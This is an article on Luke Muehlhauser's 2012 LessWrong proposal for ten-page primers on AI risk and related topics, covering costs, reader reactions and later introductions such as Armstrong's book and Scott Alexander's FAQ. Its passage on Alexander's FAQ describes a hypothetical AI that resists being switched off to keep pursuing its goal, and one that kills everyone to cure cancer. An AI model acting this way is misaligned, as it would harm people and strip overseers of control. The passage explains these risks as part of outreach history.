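# Luke Muehlhauser's 2012 proposal for "Short Primers on Crucial Topics"

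## What the 2012 post proposed

"Short Primers on Crucial Topics" is a funding proposal by Luke Muehlhauser, then executive director of the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. He posted it on the web forum LessWrong on 31 May 2012, according to the site's archive. He suggested that donors could pay for introductions of about ten pages each to subjects the institute cared about. He named five example subjects and estimated the cost of an introduction. The post is a few hundred words long and belongs to a series of such proposals, *How to Purchase AI Risk Reduction* (2012), whose index Muehlhauser posted the next day.

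### The institute, the forum and their vocabulary

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, founded the Singularity Institute in 2000. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. In a Reddit question-and-answer session, Muehlhauser called it the largest organisation working to make smarter-than-human AI safe, and described it as "basically a math research institute plus an advocacy group". The primers were part of the advocacy work, though Muehlhauser also hoped to show them to mathematicians.

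LessWrong's readers were the institute's natural audience. According to the EA Forum's entry on the site, it grew out of Overcoming Bias, a group blog that began in November 2006 with Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson as its main authors. Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in March 2009 and moved his old posts there as its first content. The forum's stated subject was rationality, meaning both forming accurate beliefs and acting effectively on one's goals. Readers knew his posts as "the Sequences" because he had grouped them by theme to be read in a set order. *Rationality: Abridged*, a later condensation, describes the originals as two years of daily posts, written between 2006 and 2009, on belief, decision-making and the science, mathematics and philosophy underneath them. The amount of reading this required explains much of what Muehlhauser wanted to fix.

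Muehlhauser could assume that LessWrong's regulars knew his terms. An existential risk is one that could end humanity or permanently destroy its potential. The institute used "AI risk" to mean the risk that advanced AI ends human civilisation. This concern rested on the hypothesis of an intelligence explosion, in which an AI able to improve its own design becomes better at improving it, and so quickly becomes far more intelligent than humans. "Friendly AI" was the institute's name for a self-improving AI that would keep humane values through all those changes, and also for the research on how to build one. In his *Singularity FAQ*, Muehlhauser described the task as building a system with a goal that it "stably retains" while it "edits its own code". Optimal philanthropy, which was not about AI, meant working out where a donation does the most good. People soon began calling it effective altruism.

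### The argument for short texts

Muehlhauser believed that the Sequences, and the website where the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom kept his papers, had been "incredibly effective" at gathering people who cared about existential risk. Some of these people worked on the problem directly, and others gave money, which he thought perhaps mattered more. But he thought most people who could make a difference would probably never take the time to read the Sequences or a stack of academic papers, so he proposed that the institute offer them something shorter.

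He gave no figures for any of this, and the inference has a weakness. Someone who finishes hundreds of blog posts on rationality has shown unusual patience and interest, and may have been close to agreeing before starting. If the Sequences worked partly because their length selected such readers or gave them months to change their minds, then ten pages would not have the same effect on a busier person. Muehlhauser did not discuss this possibility.

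Muehlhauser did have an example, his own online introduction to AI risk, *Facing the Singularity*. It still lacked its last chapter because he was waiting for work from remote researchers. On its LessWrong discussion page, which carries the later title *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*, he described it as an attempt to explain why he thought Alan Turing, Stephen Hawking and others had been right to warn about the subject, and what people could do about it. He reported that several people, including Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, were already sending it to newcomers as a standard introduction. PDF and Kindle versions would follow once it was complete.

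The new primers would do the same for topics like Existential Risk, AI Risk, Friendly AI, Optimal Philanthropy and Rationality. The AI Risk topic overlapped with *Facing the Singularity*, which Muehlhauser had nearly finished and which the series index recommends as a "quick primer on AI risk". He wanted the new texts to be accurate, concise, fun to read and emotionally engaging. Every section and major idea would have links and references to a fuller treatment on LessWrong or in an academic paper, so a reader could stop after ten pages or keep going.

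Muehlhauser had reason to know that accuracy would be hard to achieve at that length. When he posted the *Singularity FAQ*, one reader complained of tripping over every other sentence and began a list of corrections. The reader thought Muehlhauser had no basis for saying that keeping a goal stable under self-modification was perhaps the main difficulty in designing Friendly AI. A short introduction needs sentences like that to orient newcomers, but specialists may well dispute them.

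Muehlhauser also suggested that the institute could print copies of the primers and leave them lying around wherever it thought they mattered most, such as the top mathematics, computer science and formal philosophy departments in the English-speaking world.

Muehlhauser thought the main obstacle was finding good writers who knew the material. He named three people who might qualify: Yudkowsky, himself, and "Yvain", the pen name under which the psychiatrist Scott Alexander wrote on LessWrong. All three were busy with other things, so he proposed reducing the main author's work by delegating as much as possible to the institute's remote researchers, writers and editors.

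### What it would cost

Muehlhauser's cost estimate for one primer had three parts, and translations were extra. Covering all five example topics would cost five times as much, a total he did not calculate in the post.

| Item | One primer | Five primers |
|---|---|---|
| Main author's time | 80 hours | 400 hours |
| Remote research (statistics, references) | $4,000 | $20,000 |
| Book design, Kindle version and other production | $1,000 | $5,000 |
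| Total in cash | $5,000 | $25,000 |
| Translation into one further language | $2,000 | $10,000 |

Four fifths of the money would go to research help. The estimate lists 400 hours of the author's time, or ten full working weeks, but gives them no dollar value. The five primers would therefore cost $25,000 only if someone else were already paying the author or the author worked for free. The estimate also omits printing, although printed copies were part of the idea.

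Muehlhauser based the 80-hour estimate on *Facing the Singularity*, which he described as similar in length to the proposed primers. He had spent about 60 hours on it so far, and he added some padding. He noted that the estimate assumed he was the author, and that a slower or less knowledgeable writer would need more time.

Muehlhauser, questionably, treated a primer as similar in length to *Facing the Singularity*. A commenter put *Facing the Singularity* at about 14,000 words and guessed that a ten-page primer would be perhaps 3,000. At Muehlhauser's own pace of roughly 230 words an hour, 3,000 words would take about 13 hours, so either he had something much longer than ten pages in mind or his estimate was very generous. A generous estimate could be justified, since condensing a hard subject into ten accurate pages can take longer than writing thirty loose ones, but he did not make that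 argument.

Of the cost estimates, commenters challenged the one for translation most sharply. One had heard from an employee of a book publisher that the firm paid good translators about 8 euros per 1,000 words, or 800 euros for a 100,000-word book in Romanian. Another calculated that, at this rate, four translations of *Facing the Singularity* would cost around $600 and four of a 3,000-word primer around $100, whereas Muehlhauser's figure of $2,000 per translation implied $8,000. This commenter acknowledged that the $2,000 also paid for several translators to check and improve the text, but still thought it far too high. A third replied that there are always unforeseen costs, and that in practice one needs one and a half to two times the money one can account for beforehand.

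That rule of thumb narrows the eighty-fold gap only slightly. But the low rate comes from one remark about one publisher, and the example was Romanian, so it is weak evidence of what a careful German or Japanese translation of an argument full of technical terms would cost. Muehlhauser's figure was probably too high for a 3,000-word text, but for a 14,000-word text it works out to about 14 cents a word, which is much easier to defend.

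### What readers made of it

The post drew 24 comments and has 35 points from 27 votes in LessWrong's archive. The first commenter thanked Muehlhauser for his specific proposals and said they made donating much more tempting, whichever one the institute chose. Another, who hadn't done any cost-benefit analysis, said the primers gave "by far the most fuzzies" of the three proposals so far, but wondered whether this was just because they liked *Facing the Singularity*.

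Early in the thread, one reader disputed the shortage of writers, doubting that only top LessWrong contributors could usefully produce such introductions. Muehlhauser replied that he had never said "only" and asked for suggestions. Nobody in the thread responded with a list of candidates.

The same reader liked the idea overall but warned the institute to think twice before it became known for leaving books that promoted its ideas lying around. The practice clearly resembles leaving religious tracts, which would have been awkward for an organisation that wanted mathematicians to take it seriously. Another commenter preferred flyers, arguing that they would cost far less per person reached, looked more like what ordinary charities do, and might make a better sales pitch than a book cover if they pointed to a website. Handing them out would also give LessWrong users some practice in being turned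 down. This commenter knew of someone in the Berkeley area who would distribute flyers cheaply, and recalled that a friend had already tried and failed to get Michael Anissimov of the institute to design one.

Anissimov replied in the thread that he would gladly write a flyer with someone who knew the issues extremely well. He said it had to be of high quality to make a good impression, and he felt it was too much responsibility to take on alone. His other assignments also prevented him from doing it. So the shortage Muehlhauser had described for ten-page primers also applied to a single-sheet flyer.

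Commenters also worried about the primers' appearance. One advised at least doubling the $1,000 production budget to make them look appealing and perhaps include illustrations, and the suggestion met with agreement. Doubling it would raise the cash cost of five primers to $30,000. Muehlhauser had illustrated the post with a mock cover in the style of Oxford University Press's "Very Short Introductions", a well-known series of pocket guides by academics. A user called gjm asked whether this was a joke for LessWrong or a design for actual publications. If it was a real design, gjm wrote, such a blatant copy might ring some readers' "confidence-trick alarm bells", as it had gjm's. The objection was a good one, because a borrowed cover would have suggested an endorsement that Oxford had not given, and the academics Muehlhauser hoped to win over were the readers most likely to notice.

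A harsher critic objected to the model itself, writing that the header, title and text of *Facing the Singularity* were all wrong for anyone not already inclined to believe it. *Facing the Singularity* opened by announcing that machines would surpass human intelligence and ability sometime this century, and that this would be the most important event in history. The critic offered a replacement with a title about "the advent of an advanced optimization process", which gave only a "non-negligible probability" that such processes would appear this century. It then outlined the rest of the paper: how powerful the processes might be, why they might take no account of human values, what harm could result, what research should come first, and where to read more. Another commenter agreed that the problem was real but thought the rewrite made things worse, because such a technical title and introduction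 would bore sceptics instead of putting them off, and asked whether it was sarcastic.

Both had a point, and they were partly talking about different things. The critic had changed the vocabulary as well as the level of confidence. A writer could keep the plain words and still say that machines may overtake people this century, which a sceptic can examine without first accepting it. It is less clear whether such an opening would be as emotionally engaging as Muehlhauser wanted.

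One commenter doubted that someone like the eminent mathematician Terence Tao would read a primer, and proposed a test: try, without too much effort, to get somebody important to read *Facing the Singularity*, and reconsider the project if that failed. The commenter had posted links to a personal website in online discussions among people of similar calibre and watched the live traffic, seldom seeing more than two clicks even when over twenty people were talking. The commenter conceded that an unknown blogger has no claim on such people's time, but asked how they would know that *Facing the Singularity* deserved more of it. Reaching them would probably take an intermediary whose recommendations they already followed.

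This is weak evidence about primers, but it fits the one success Muehlhauser reported. Tallinn and others were sending *Facing the Singularity* to people themselves, so each copy came with a recommendation, which a booklet left on a common room table lacks.

Translation also mattered less if top academics were the audience. One reader pointed out that people in leading departments everywhere speak English. Another had met academics who got by in English but might miss subtle points and reasoned better in their own language. A third replied that by 1997 more than 95 per cent of the articles in the Science Citation Index, a large database of research journals, were in English, and doubted that any top philosopher was unable to follow a complicated argument in it. That makes $2,000 per translation hard to justify for the departments Muehlhauser had in mind, though he had not said that translations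 were for them.

One commenter would have first funded the scholarly wiki about AI risk that Muehlhauser had proposed six days earlier. The commenter joked that by filling in the details of the argument, the wiki would produce more Luke Muehlhausers relative to Holden Karnofskys. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had just posted a long critique of the institute on LessWrong, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky 2012). Muehlhauser had read a draft and told him that his complaints were either correct or mistaken but not yet answered "in clear argumentative writing". A primer could introduce the argument to new readers, but Karnofsky already knew it and lacked an answer to his objections.

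## What the proposal shows about the institute's priorities in 2011 and 2012

The primers were the third of nine proposals that Muehlhauser posted between 25 May and 6 June 2012 and gathered in *How to Purchase AI Risk Reduction*. The first proposal was for a wiki. Kaj Sotala, who did research for the institute, commented that almost any use of money can sound attractive and that the crucial question was "would this be the most useful thing". Muehlhauser agreed, and his later posts gave donors other projects to compare with the wiki. He never ranked the proposals, so readers have to infer the institute's priorities from its cost estimates, its plans and what it had already paid for.

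### Nine things a donor could buy

Some of the proposals were meant to explain the institute's ideas. Besides the wiki and the primers, Muehlhauser suggested conversations and "basics" papers for people trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's. In *Raising safety-consciousness among AGI researchers* (2012), he named Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, as the kind of person to reach. Others were for recruiting: enlarging the field of AI risk research, attracting young mathematicians, and working towards a team that could build Friendly AI. The rest were for research, and covered grants to academics, a document on the open technical problems in Friendly AI, and strategic research, Muehlhauser's term for work on how the future of AI may unfold and which actions would improve it.

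This sorting is loose, because Muehlhauser expected several of the projects to recruit people as well. In *Building the AI Risk Research Community* (2012), he counted the wiki among the ways to enlarge the field. In *Reaching young math/compsci talent* (2012), he hoped the open-problems document would attract even people who thought AI risk unimportant.

Muehlhauser put figures on these items:

| Item | Staff time | Cash |
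|---|---|---|
| Scholarly wiki on AI risk | 1,920 hours | $414,000 |
| Document on open problems in Friendly AI | 2 months of Yudkowsky's time, 150 hours of Muehlhauser's | $40,000 |
| Summer rationality programme for gifted high-school students | not given | about $30,000 |
| Introductory paper by an academic philosopher | not given | $20,000 |
| Survey paper on responses to AI risk | 30 hours | $5,500 |
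| One primer | 80 hours | $5,000 |

Muehlhauser valued the wiki's staff hours at about $48,000, or $25 an hour. At that rate, the author's 80 hours on a primer would cost $2,000, bringing the total to $7,000.

The $20,000 was a grant to the philosopher Rachael Briggs for an introduction to timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's account of how an agent should choose when others can predict its choices. Muehlhauser thought Briggs explained things well, and *The Philosopher's Annual* had twice picked a Briggs paper as one of the ten best of the year. The institute required publication in one of ten named journals. The same money would have paid for four primers, or nearly three counting the author's time. One commenter thought $20,000 was a lot for a typical peer-reviewed article, but suspected that one paper by Briggs would get more attention than dozens by other people.

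So the institute was paying partly for a writer's reputation among philosophers. This grant is better evidence of what the institute valued than the prices on a list of suggestions, because it had already been awarded when the primers were still only an idea. But the grant was also for an introduction, so the institute evidently cared about clear exposition and would pay well for it when the readers were academics.

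The survey paper cost about as much as a primer but needed far less of Muehlhauser's time. Sotala was writing most of it for $5,000, whereas Muehlhauser assumed he would write a primer himself. This fits his view that good writers who knew the subject were scarce.

### The strategic plan of August 2011

The institute's strategic plan, published in August 2011, set four top priorities for 2011–2012: public-facing research on creating a "positive singularity", meaning a good outcome from the arrival of smarter-than-human AI; outreach, education and fundraising; a more effective organisation; and the Singularity Summit, a conference the institute had founded in 2006. A year later, Muehlhauser marked all four with "Check" in the *August 2012 Newsletter* (2012), now online under the institute's later name, MIRI. He reported that the institute had more peer-reviewed publications in 2012 than in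 all previous years combined, but thought it was "a bit behind" where he had hoped, largely because it had put so much work into launching the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a separate organisation for teaching reasoning skills.

Four ticks are not very informative when one of the goals is "improved organizational effectiveness", which almost any year's work could satisfy. The plan also had more specific goals, and MIRI (2012) reported in its July newsletter that it had recruited about a dozen remote researchers, published a guide to running LessWrong meetups and obtained $40,000 a month in free Google advertising. The meetup guide was in the same numbered section of the plan as progress in decision theory, some of it made on LessWrong. That suggests the institute saw the forum as a place both to do research and to find supporters.

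In the summer of 2012, the institute planned to finish *Facing the Singularity* in the coming year and publish it and the Sequences as ebooks. The primers were optional, as the institute did not list them among its plans but referred readers to Muehlhauser's series for what it "might do with additional funding".

### Why rationality and philanthropy were on the list

Muehlhauser did not explain why he included rationality and optimal philanthropy, which are not about AI, but his account of the institute's history makes the choice easier to understand. In the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), he wrote that for 12 years it had "largely focused on movement-building", through the Summit, LessWrong and other programmes. He said the institute had needed supporters and "a pool of potential researchers", and he thought it now had enough of both to shift towards research in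 2013. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), he similarly said that the organisation had worked on community-building, rationality training and strategic research for most of its history.

The staffing in June 2012 supports this. Muehlhauser counted about four AI risk researchers at the institute, but the people he named add up to about one and a half full-time researchers: 40 per cent of Carl Shulman's time, a quarter of Muehlhauser's own and 90 per cent of Sotala's. Yudkowsky was helping to launch CFAR before going back to research.

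Muehlhauser also thought Friendly AI research needed rational people. In *Building toward a Friendly AI team* (2012), he wanted members who had the mathematical ability of International Mathematical Olympiad medallists and were also trustworthy, altruistic, deeply committed to reducing AI risk and "unusually rational". Rationality would help them avoid philosophical confusion and work well as a group. He suspected that almost nobody met all these conditions. Since mathematical ability seemed hardest to change, he proposed finding mathematicians and training them in AI risk and rationality.

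The summer programme, called SPARC, would start this earlier. It would have no classes on existential risk, but Muehlhauser expected it to draw talented students "toward efficient altruism in general". A commenter asked why it should do better than established mathematics camps, and was told that those camps taught different things and "don't put these young students into contact with us".

Muehlhauser thought one of the institute's best tools for reaching such people was *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's novel-length fan fiction about a scientifically minded Harry Potter. He planned to print its opening chapters cheaply in Taiwan and distribute them to leading mathematics and computer science departments, much as he had suggested for printed primers. *Reaching young math/compsci talent* appeared two days after the primers post, so he was considering fiction and primers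 for the same readers at about the same time.

The institute seems to have believed that people trained to reason well would also be easier to persuade. In its July newsletter, it wrote that thinking rationally about the future means comparing expected values, weighing uncertain risks and not favouring short-term outcomes over long-term ones. Someone with those habits is more likely to take seriously a danger that is uncertain and distant but very large. Optimal philanthropy could have a similar effect on donors, since a person looking for the most good per dollar may end up considering existential risk. This is an inference, as Muehlhauser never said that the two primers were meant to prepare readers for the case about AI. In *So You Want to Save the World*, however, he listed "raising the sanity waterline", or making people in general more rational, among the strategies for reducing the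 danger that might deserve priority over work on Friendly AI theory.

A commenter on the team proposal pointed out that a highly rational person would be quite uncertain about morality, and about whether AI risk was the best thing to work on, and would be ready to change their mind. Muehlhauser wanted people whom Google or a hedge fund could not lure away, but training in rationality might lead some recruits to decide they should leave the project. He had partly allowed for this by arguing that capable, altruistic people who cared about AI risk would be useful even if the institute's own team turned out to be a bad idea.

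### The scholarly wiki

The wiki was a much larger attempt to solve the same problem as the primers. In *A Scholarly AI Risk Wiki* (2012), Muehlhauser listed more than a hundred possible articles, which would be free to read and written by selected authors at roughly the level of *Scientific American*. The total cost of $462,000, including staff time, works out to a little over $4,000 per article, which is less than the cost of a primer.

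Muehlhauser wrote that anyone who wanted a clear picture of AI risk had to read several books and hundreds of articles and posts, fill in the missing steps, and then spend dozens of hours talking to leading experts. Much of the research existed only in the heads and private documents of people like Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Shulman. He had been pressing for better writing since before he joined the institute. In *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director* he recalled arguing in March 2011 that publishing in mainstream journals would make the institute more credible, impress some donors and help other researchers understand the problems. Short, well-referenced papers would also save the institute from answering the same questions repeatedly.

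Muehlhauser quoted a complaint from Chris Hallquist, who had tried to write about Yudkowsky's debate with Robin Hanson and found that even his best guesses at the missing steps left him with very little. A commenter on the wiki proposal thought Karnofsky's critique, published that same month, showed that the gaps in the institute's case were hurting its credibility.

Muehlhauser argued that a linear text was a poor format for a subject this complicated. The philosopher David Chalmers had published a clear 65-page article on it in 2010, but even that could answer only a tiny fraction of the objections that readers find obvious. On a wiki, a reader who already expected AI soon could skip to why confining it might fail. This argument also applies to a ten-page primer, which would have to rely on links for the hard parts. One commenter raised a regularly updated book as an alternative, because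 an argument can be easier to follow from the beginning, but also listed advantages of a wiki, such as ease of use.

Wei Dai, whose work on decision theory the institute counted as original research, objected most sharply. He would have preferred the institute to write down its unpublished ideas, improve the existing LessWrong wiki and try to make AI risk a proper academic discipline. He had noticed that Muehlhauser tended to write up the basics of a subject and then stop, "petering out before actually getting to the good stuff", and he did not want the whole institute to repeat this on a larger scale.

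Muehlhauser replied that all three suggestions were already "in the works". Shulman was putting some of his ideas on his blog, remote researchers were due to work on the LessWrong wiki, and Muehlhauser was writing the survey paper with Sotala and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. He did not respond to the remark about petering out, which would have been awkward to deny while *Facing the Singularity* was unfinished. He published its final chapters that summer.

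The institute took Wei Dai's cheaper option first. In November it announced *AI risk-related improvements to the LW wiki* (2012), crediting his suggestion and describing the work as preparation for the more ambitious wiki. The project's manager had prioritized content over presentation, and some articles still had problems with grammar and style. By December the institute counted over 120 updated pages, including entries on Friendly AI and optimal philanthropy. Primers could link to these pages, but the pages were reference entries, and Muehlhauser had wanted the primers to be fun to read.

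### What researchers were asked to write

In November 2012 Muehlhauser also updated *Desired articles on AI risk?* (2012), a list of articles for a different readership. It names 17 forthcoming works and 26 that he wished researchers were writing. The 26 include "AI Takeoff Scenarios", "Will Values Converge?", "AI Risk: Private Projects vs. Government Projects" and "Self-Modification and Löb's Theorem".

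Löb's theorem is a result in mathematical logic. If a sufficiently strong formal system can prove the statement "if P is provable, then P is true", it can already prove P. Such a system, if consistent, therefore cannot prove that everything it proves is true. This is a problem for an AI trying to prove a redesigned version of itself safe, because it would have to trust conclusions that the new version reached by the same rules.

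Another title, "Intelligence Explosion: The Proportionality Thesis", concerns the assumption that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers thought rejecting this assumption might be the most promising way to resist the argument for an intelligence explosion, and he was mildly disappointed that none of the 27 commentators on his article focused on it. A primer on AI risk could have explained the assumption to newcomers, but Muehlhauser also wanted researchers to examine it.

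None of the five primer topics was a technical or strategic question of this kind, and neither rationality nor optimal philanthropy appears among the 26 titles. Muehlhauser had limited that list to AI risk, so their absence is weak evidence of the institute's priorities. The two lists differ mostly because they were written for different readers.

The institute had less to offer people once it had persuaded them. Muehlhauser wrote in *Proposal for "Open Problems in Friendly AI"* (2012) that newly convinced people often first asked about the technical research agenda. The institute had not yet explained much of it, and he thought much of it should stay secret, as one might conceal the DNA of an engineered virus. A successful primer would therefore have sent mathematicians to an institute that had published few technical problems. By July Yudkowsky was planning a series of posts on the problems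 that were safe to share, and he had put his books on rationality on hold while he worked on other projects.

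## What was written on the five topics from 2012 to 2016

When Muehlhauser reviewed MIRI's outreach and non-technical research for 2013, he listed dozens of books, papers, posts and interviews but did not mention the five primers. Some of the texts he listed served the same purpose as a primer, as did a few by people outside MIRI. Most of these were about AI risk.

### Two short books on AI risk

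According to MIRI's August 2012 newsletter, the last two chapters of *Facing the Singularity* covered what people could do to make a good outcome more likely and what benefits that outcome would bring. In April 2013 MIRI reissued the text as an ebook titled *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*, which it announced in *Facing the Intelligence Explosion ebook*. MIRI's download page, also titled *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*, listed a suggested price of $2.99 and a minimum of $0.00.

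Muehlhauser reported in MIRI's *2013 in Review* that MIRI recorded 1,379 purchases of the ebook from April to November 2013, or roughly 170 a month. Some buyers may have paid nothing. The book's website had 2,336 visitors a month, so it probably reached more people than the ebook did.

This text is certainly connected with the proposal, because it was Muehlhauser's model for the others. It suited newcomers, but at about 14,000 words it was much longer than the ten pages suggested in the 2012 post. *Facing the Intelligence Explosion* (Muehlhauser, 2013) credits Florent Berthet with the French translation and David Althaus and Dominik Seitz with the German. In a comment on *Engaging First Introductions to AI Risk* (2013), a reading list by a LessWrong user, Muehlhauser wrote that most of the book was old and that he would now write it "pretty differently".

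MIRI commissioned the other short book from Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed. Armstrong wrote it in late 2012 under the working title "AI-Risk Primer", and MIRI published it as *Smarter Than Us* on 17 February 2014. It is the work most likely to have come from the proposal, because Armstrong wrote it within months of the post, on one of the five topics, and its working title used Muehlhauser's word "primer". But neither MIRI's release notice, *New eBook*, nor Muehlhauser's review of 2013 mentions the 2012 post, so the connection is an inference.

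MIRI explained that the book was late because nobody on staff had time to turn the manuscript into an ebook. Muehlhauser had expected finding an author to be the difficulty, but MIRI quickly found a capable one for this book, and the manuscript then waited more than a year.

In *Smarter Than Us*, Armstrong (2014) argues that humans control the future because they are the cleverest species, though neither the strongest nor the fastest. If machines became cleverer than humans, they would take control, and the result would depend on the goals people had given them. A computer does what its instructions state, which may differ from what the programmer meant. To be safe, programmers would have to specify human values in full, defining every vague term and settling every odd case, for a mind that shares none of our background. Philosophers have tried for thousands of years to describe an ideal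 world and still disagree. Armstrong also thinks a nearly correct list of values could produce almost none of the value programmers wanted, rather than 99 per cent of it. For example, if they got only the definition of consciousness wrong, the AI might build a flourishing world with nobody in it who could feel anything.

At about 60 pages, the book was also much longer than the proposed primers. One LessWrong reader, who had wanted MIRI to have introductions of 200, 2,000, 20,000 and 200,000 words, thought *Smarter Than Us* was perfect as the short book. But the reader did not know which short article to recommend and thought MIRI should pick one. The short article was the closest in length to a primer, so in 2014 a well-informed supporter still had no standard text of about that length to send people.

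The AI researcher Ben Goertzel reviewed the book in *H+ Magazine* on 28 February 2014. He called it lucid and was pleased that it lacked the insider vocabulary common in MIRI's circle, but he disagreed with the plan behind it. He wrote that Armstrong seemed to believe analytical philosophy was likely to save the world by making human values precise enough to structure an AI's goals, and added, "I really doubt it!" The passage is reproduced in the comments on *GO FAI a Kite!* (2014), a blog post scornful of AI researchers in general.

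Armstrong replied that he expected something more limited from philosophy. He thought it could divide the problem into parts, such as keeping an AI's goals stable or modelling fuzzy human concepts, and solve some of them at least partly. It could also show which gaps remained and expose hidden assumptions in other people's solutions, so that researchers could discard the naive solutions. This is a reasonable defence of philosophy as preparation, but Armstrong concedes a good deal to Goertzel by making it, because identifying the gaps does not fill them. Goertzel added a response to the end of his article, and Armstrong remarked that he had already addressed the point several times.

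MIRI did not at first plan a print edition, although Muehlhauser had earlier shown interest in printed primers. He told LessWrong readers that comparing the printing options would probably take several hours of staff time, and that this was about the twentieth most important decision he would make that week. A reader who had self-published three books recommended a service, and MIRI later published a print edition.

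### Alexander's FAQ and a test of four introductions

In September 2016, Scott Alexander, one of the three possible authors Muehlhauser had named in 2012, published *Superintelligence FAQ*, an introduction to AI risk loosely adapted from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He doesn't mention being commissioned to write it. In *AI Persuasion Experiment*, a post on his blog Slate Star Codex, he wrote that he had been trying to write a persuasive essay about AI risk and wanted to see whether anyone else's was better before promoting his own. The FAQ therefore seems to have been his own project, though it filled the same need as a primer.

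LessWrong estimates that the FAQ takes 27 minutes to read, which suggests around 7,000 words. Alexander answers a sceptic's objections in order. One is that AI is still less clever than a rat. He replies that evolution took about fifty million years to get from rat-like animals to chimps but only about five million to get from chimps to humans, so an AI as clever as a chimp might overtake people soon afterwards. Another is that a computer only does what people tell it to do. Alexander thinks that is the danger. An AI told to cure cancer as quickly and surely as possible, and given no other values, could do it by launching nuclear missiles and killing everyone. Such a machine might also be hard to switch off. If its goal is to calculate digits of pi, it can't do so once it is off, so it has a reason to resist.

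This is concrete and fun to read, as Muehlhauser had wanted, but some of the arithmetic is wrong. In one of Alexander's examples, an AI makes a breakthrough in AI research about every nine days, gets 10 per cent faster each time, and is making one every second by the night of 29 March. If each interval is the previous one divided by 1.1, all the intervals add up to about 9.1 × 11, or 100 days, so the runaway would come around 10 April. On 29 March the AI would still need about a day per breakthrough. His point that the runaway happens still holds, but a primer was supposed to be accurate as well as vivid. A reader also noticed that Alexander had defined a petaflop, a measure of computing speed, as a thousand times smaller than it is.

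A later commenter doubted the cancer example, arguing that "cure cancer" and "nuke humanity" differ so much in meaning and associations that an AI could be designed to distinguish them. Another replied that the early warnings were based on an AI trained purely by reinforcement learning (through rewards for results) and still applied to such systems. In 2023, one LessWrong user still called the FAQ their go-to text for laymen but wished for a more up-to-date one.

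Alexander also tested a draft of the FAQ against three other introductions. He asked about three thousand of his blog's readers to read one essay each, assigned by the last digit of their birth date. A control group got an essay by the physicist Sean Carroll on whether we live in a simulation. Alexander removed the authors' names, and about two thirds of the participants had no idea who had written their essay. In Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (2016), he reported that average concern about AI risk had risen by 0.5 points on a ten-point scale. The four essays on AI raised concern more than the control did, but the differences among the four were not statistically significant. About two thirds of the effect remained after a month.

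This is better evidence of persuasion than counts of purchases or visitors, but it probably overstates the essays' effect. One commenter suggested that people were politely agreeing with a blogger they liked. Alexander had skipped the opening questions for half the sample so that they would not know what number to raise, but the commenter pointed out that this would not remove politeness. The participants were also unusually patient, with 70 per cent saying they had finished their essay, and the results do not show whether a busy mathematician would have started reading. Only about 2 per cent had never heard of the debate. Those with just a little familiarity became 0.8 points more concerned, which was not clearly different from the average.

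Lyle Cantor, who wrote one of the essays, pointed out that his was about a fifth as long as the others and had done only slightly worse, so ten pages might persuade people nearly as well as fifty. But Cantor's group lost an unusual amount of its gain over the month, which Alexander attributed to noise. Several readers also disliked the essay's academic style, and one stopped reading where Cantor told her what she was thinking and got it wrong. Because the test included only one short essay, the effects of its length and style can't be separated.

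Scott Alexander concluded on Slate Star Codex, while acknowledging that he might be overinterpreting noise, that people might as well send newcomers *The AI Revolution*, by Tim Urban of the blog Wait But Why. The first part of Urban's essay had been shared 22,000 times on social media. Alexander was recommending an outsider's introduction over his own, which supports the reader who had doubted in 2012 that only top LessWrong contributors could write the primers.

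### Friendly AI

Muehlhauser and Bostrom's *Why We Need Friendly AI* appeared online in 2013 and then in an early 2014 issue of *Think*, a philosophy journal for general readers. It was seven pages long, closer to the proposed length than either of the books on AI risk. MIRI listed the paper as one of four from 2013 that it had aimed at journals, without connecting it to the primers.

MIRI also had a small website, Friendly-AI.com, which drew about 50 visitors a month in 2013. Muehlhauser called the traffic to MIRI's small sites negligible and said he had expected this. The site for *Facing the Intelligence Explosion* had more than forty times as many visitors.

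*FAI FAQ draft*, a sample answer from a planned FAQ, is an earlier text from when MIRI was still the Singularity Institute. It describes the institute's own approach, in which the AI's goals would come from humanity's "Coherent Extrapolated Volition", or roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. The draft shows how hard the subject was to introduce briefly, because a newcomer would need several more paragraphs to see why anyone would build an AI around this idea.

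Muehlhauser had surveyed the field's open problems in *So You Want to Save the World*, but by August 2013 he thought the survey "embarrassingly inadequate" and did not want newcomers to read it. He explained in the comments on *Engaging First Introductions to AI Risk* that the survey was too cheeky, only gestured at the problems and left out some of the most important ones. He also thought it was basically the only one available.

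The reading list, compiled more than a year after the proposal, is good evidence of what was still missing. Its compiler wanted short texts for intelligent people without the background or jargon, and chose 20, 16 of them by Yudkowsky and most of them old blog posts. The compiler then named 12 questions that still needed clear, compact answers, including what the biggest open problems in Friendly AI were and why it is hard to give an AI predictable goals.

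### Rationality

By July 2012 CFAR had a page called *What is Rationality?* on its new website. In that month's newsletter, MIRI wrote that the page "may now be the best short introduction to rationality available". MIRI was helping to launch CFAR, so its opinion was hardly independent. CFAR needed such a page for its own purposes, and MIRI did not connect it with the primers in the newsletter.

In August, Muehlhauser and Alex Altair, a visiting fellow, published a tutorial on Solomonoff induction, a mathematical ideal of how to learn from evidence. It opens with people disagreeing about whether television makes you smarter, and compares the search for truth to following a cake recipe. The tone is close to what Muehlhauser wanted for the primers, but the subject is too specialised for a general introduction. MIRI's 2013 posts for LessWrong on estimation and measurement were also specialised,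 covering particular skills.

MIRI's biggest publication on rationality was *Rationality: From AI to Zombies* (2015), an edited ebook of the Sequences with more than 300 essays. It made the Sequences easier to read in order, but it didn't help people who would never get through them. *Rationality: Abridged* later summarised the essays to give newcomers a shorter version. Goertzel treated the collection largely as a work about AI. His *Superintelligence* (2015), a 33-page journal essay, discussed it alongside Bostrom's book and was more than three times the length of a primer.

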